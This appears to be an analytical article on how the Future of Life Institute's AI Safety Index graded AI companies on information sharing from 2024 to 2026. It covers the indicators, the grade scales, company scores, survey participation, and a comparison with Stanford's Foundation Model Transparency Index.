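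- **Survey engagement:** whether it answered FLI's own questionnaire.
- **Incident reporting:** whether it has committed to telling governments about serious incidents and dangerous capabilities, and what it has already reported.
- **Extreme risks:** whether the company and its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic and share evidence about it.

Five of the six indicators in 2025 concern disclosure, compared with two of the five in 2024. The last one combines two of the 2024 indicators, testimony and leaders' public statements.

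FLI called the new set of indicators "updated and improved". It wanted them to reveal real differences between companies, have enough public evidence behind them and favour what companies have done over what they have promised. It gave no specific reason for renaming the category, moving lobbying or dropping the FMTI. It may have dropped the FMTI because the latest edition was more than a year old and scored models that the companies had since superseded.

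FLI also replaced the grading scale. In paraphrase, the new descriptions are:

| Grade | Transparency |
|---|---|
| A | Exemplary, so that everyone with a stake can make informed decisions about safety |
| B | Strong enough to support oversight and public understanding |
| C | Moderate, with the company selective about what it discloses |
| D | Limited, which makes the risks harder to assess |
| F | Negligible or deceptive |

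Every grade description in the 2025 scale covers openness, so a reviewer can fail a company for secrecy alone. The descriptions no longer mention a company's stance on regulation. This fixes the main fault of the 2024 scale, but the new scale is vaguer. Reviewers in 2024 could check whether a company's lobbyists opposed safety laws, whereas in 2025 each reviewer had to decide how much disclosure counts as "strong". FLI again let reviewers weight the indicators as they liked.

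FLI seems to have dropped the automatic penalty for not answering its survey. It said that it averaged the reviewers' grades and mentioned no deduction, and reviewers now weighed survey engagement along with the other evidence. The scores also rule out a full-point penalty. Anthropic did not answer the survey and scored 3.7, so it would have needed 4.7 before the deduction, but the scale stops at 4.3.

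### The July 2025 grades

FLI sent the companies a shorter, 34-question survey on 28 May and gave them until 17 June to reply. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered. The other four did not, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which FLI was grading for the first time.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | Answered the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.63, D+ | 3.7, A- | No |
| OpenAI | 0.88, D- | 3.0, B | Yes |
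| Google DeepMind | 1.13, D | 3.0, B | No |
| xAI | 2.23, C | 2.3, C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 0, F | 1.0, D | No |
| Zhipu AI | 2.17, C | 1.0, D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0, F | No |

The reviewers praised Anthropic for warning policymakers and the public about critical risks, and for publishing its system prompts. These prompts cover Claude's website and mobile apps but not the version developers use. FLI's grading sheet also cited the programmer Simon Willison, who reported that the published prompts leave out descriptions of the model's tools.

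OpenAI earned credit for answering the survey, for its regular reports on malicious use of its models and for its Model Spec, a rule book of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave. xAI earned credit for answering the survey and for publishing its system prompts, which it did in May 2025 after its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt.

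Meta lost marks because its leaders play down extreme risks. Meta and xAI were the only companies based in G7 countries that had not completed the Hiroshima questionnaire. The reviewers found that none of the seven companies had a concrete, public process for telling governments about critical incidents.

Google DeepMind's B is harder to explain. It published neither its system prompts nor a behaviour specification, and it did not answer the survey, yet it tied with OpenAI. In its favour, FLI had recorded:

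- a completed Hiroshima questionnaire;
- a report on misuse of Gemini;
- a statement that it aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards;
- its leaders' interviews about extreme risks.

The panel's published reasons for this domain do not mention the company.

FLI again kept the individual grades confidential and did not say how many reviewers graded the domain, but the scores suggest there were very few. All seven scores exactly match the value of a letter grade, whereas 21 of the 35 scores in the other domains fall between letter grades. An average of four or more reviewers' grades would rarely match a letter grade all seven times. A single reviewer's grades would produce this pattern, although grades from several reviewers who agreed closely could also have produced it.

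### How much of the change was real

The six companies that FLI graded in both years averaged 1.34 in 2024 and 2.33 in July 2025, a rise of about one grade point. Removing the 2024 penalty could account for up to two thirds of that rise if the penalty was a full point, or about a fifth if it was 0.3. Five of the six 2025 reviewers had also served in 2024, so a more lenient panel probably doesn't explain the rise, though different members may have graded this domain.

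Anthropic gained 2.07 points without completing either survey. Removing a full-point penalty would explain about half of that, and much of the rest comes from FLI crediting older disclosures. Anthropic published the "constitution" that sets out Claude's principles in May 2023 and began publishing system prompts regularly in August 2024. Both were public before FLI finished collecting evidence for the first index, but that index had no separate indicator for either. The new conduct on the grading sheet is more modest, consisting mainly of the Hiroshima questionnaire, a report on misuse of Claude in March 2025 and further public warnings by Dario Amodei.

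Zhipu AI completed both surveys, but its score fell by 1.17 points. The 2025 evidence doesn't show that it had become more secretive. Its leaders' statements about catastrophic risk were largely the same ones that FLI had cited in 2024, when acknowledging the possibility was enough to match the description of a C. The new scale didn't guarantee a C for such statements, and Zhipu AI had no published system prompt or behaviour specification that could count in its favour instead. The survey had also changed, and none of its four sections was devoted to what companies tell governments, the subject on which Zhipu AI had reported the most in 2024.

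OpenAI answered the survey after declining to share anything the year before, and it also completed the Hiroshima questionnaire. But the first version of its Model Spec dates from May 2024, and most of its misuse reports also came out before the first index. OpenAI's gain of 2.12 points therefore reflects both new openness and credit for things the 2024 grading sheet did not cover.

xAI's score hardly moved, and its better letter comes from a rise of only 0.07. The reasons behind the score changed much more. In 2024 the reviewers had praised xAI for Musk's warnings and his support for SB 1047, and in 2025 they praised it for publishing its prompts and answering questions. The evidence for xAI's openness had therefore improved considerably, which a reader comparing the two scores would miss.

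After the redesign, Meta's lobbying no longer counted against it in this domain, but the domain also no longer included the FMTI, which had been the best evidence in Meta's favour.

### The limits that FLI acknowledged

FLI warned that because companies control what they disclose, poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. This is less of a problem in Information Sharing than in other domains, because the grade there measures disclosure itself. A careful company that publishes little could still get a D, and an A- doesn't prove that a company's work is careful.

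FLI also could not verify what the companies claimed and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Outsiders can sometimes catch an omission, as Willison did, but how closely a company follows its own specification when it trains a model is much harder for them to check. FLI noted that OpenAI's deployed models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also warned reviewers that its research for the indicator on extreme risks had not followed a formal structure, and that the results were incomplete and probably skewed by how prominently the media had reported different statements. That skew favours companies whose leaders give many interviews. DeepSeek's chief executive rarely speaks in public, and FLI's evidence includes a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. DeepSeek's silence still leaves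 information missing, but it may be weak evidence of what the company would choose to disclose.

FLI conceded that its method is "rather Western-centric" and may lower the scores of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The method rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which FLI considers less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and FLI may have missed some evidence because of language barriers. The Hiroshima questionnaire is a G7 initiative, and FLI marked both companies as outside the G7. FLI also listed Chinese rules requiring providers to promptly report detected illegal content or model misuse to the authorities. The grading sheet listed no comparable duty for Western companies, so a voluntary promise from one of them could look more impressive than a Chinese company's compliance with the law.

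### Lobbying returns

The separation of lobbying from disclosure lasted for one edition. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December, Information Sharing had ten indicators, and one of them was "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations". FLI kept the six from July and also added three that record whether a company had:

- signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act;
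- signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit;
- endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support.

With these additions, only five of the ten indicators directly measured disclosure. The other five covered what companies had signed, what their leaders said about risk and how they approached regulation. Endorsing a ban on superintelligence, for example, may show caution, but it gives the public no information about a company's models.

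The December edition added Alibaba Cloud, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) added the French company Mistral, for a total of nine. In August 2026, FLI's website still listed this July edition as the latest. FLI headed its grading sheet "Information Sharing and Public Messaging", which comes closer to the domain's original name. These are the letters in all four editions:

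| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | A- | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | D- | B | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | D | B | C | B- |
| Meta | F | D | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | C | D | C- | D |
| xAI | C | C+ | C | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D+ | D |
| Mistral | – | – | – | D- |

In July 2026, the panel again cited policy heavily in its reasons. The reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement and described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety regulation. They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's disclosure law, SB 53, for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. They also saw a gap between the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis,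 and Google's political behaviour, and a similar gap between Musk's statements and xAI's actions.

The reviewers also considered disclosure. Anthropic was the only company that published both its system prompts and a behaviour specification. OpenAI published a specification, xAI published some prompts and the other six published neither. Anthropic also replaced its constitution with a new version in January 2026 and described how it detects and reports serious incidents, in line with new duties under California and EU law. Its grade still fell from an A- to a B+, possibly because FLI now gave reviewers the relevant EU and US state rules as a baseline, which may have made some disclosures look like compliance rather than unusual openness.

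The Chinese companies' grades are also hard to interpret. By the December edition, FLI was giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, had joined the panel. Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose to a C-. FLI also noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI. Both companies' grades fell again in July 2026, although FLI still provided the explanation and Zeng was still on the panel. Z.ai received a D even though its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only company head to have endorsed the superintelligence statement.

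### Who answered the later surveys

Survey participation is easier to follow from one edition to the next than the grades:

| Edition | Companies that answered |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new participants in the December edition, although Cumming (2025) wrote in FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five companies had taken part "for the first time". Participation still rose after the automatic penalty had apparently ended. Public pressure or the shorter questionnaire may have mattered more than the penalty.

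Meta's domain grade rose in 2026, when it answered the survey for the first time, and xAI's fell when it stopped answering. The survey may have contributed to these changes, but the reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had shifted after a change of leadership. Z.ai is the only company to have answered all four surveys, and it has still received low grades.

### The FMTI as an outside check

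The Stanford-led team published a new FMTI in December 2025, about a week after FLI's third edition. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a news item from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that the industry was withholding key information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) identified critical information gaps that may require policymakers to intervene more aggressively. FLI's average for this domain had risen by a full point between its first two editions, but the FMTI does not support the idea that the industry as a whole had become more open.

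The two indexes can both be right because they measure different things. FLI's domain has had no indicator for data, labour or computing power since FLI dropped the FMTI. A company can publish its system prompts and warn about extinction while saying nothing about its training data.

Companies also choose which questionnaires to answer. Anthropic and xAI completed FLI's survey for the December edition but submitted nothing to the 2025 FMTI. FLI credited Anthropic's survey response as an increase in transparency.
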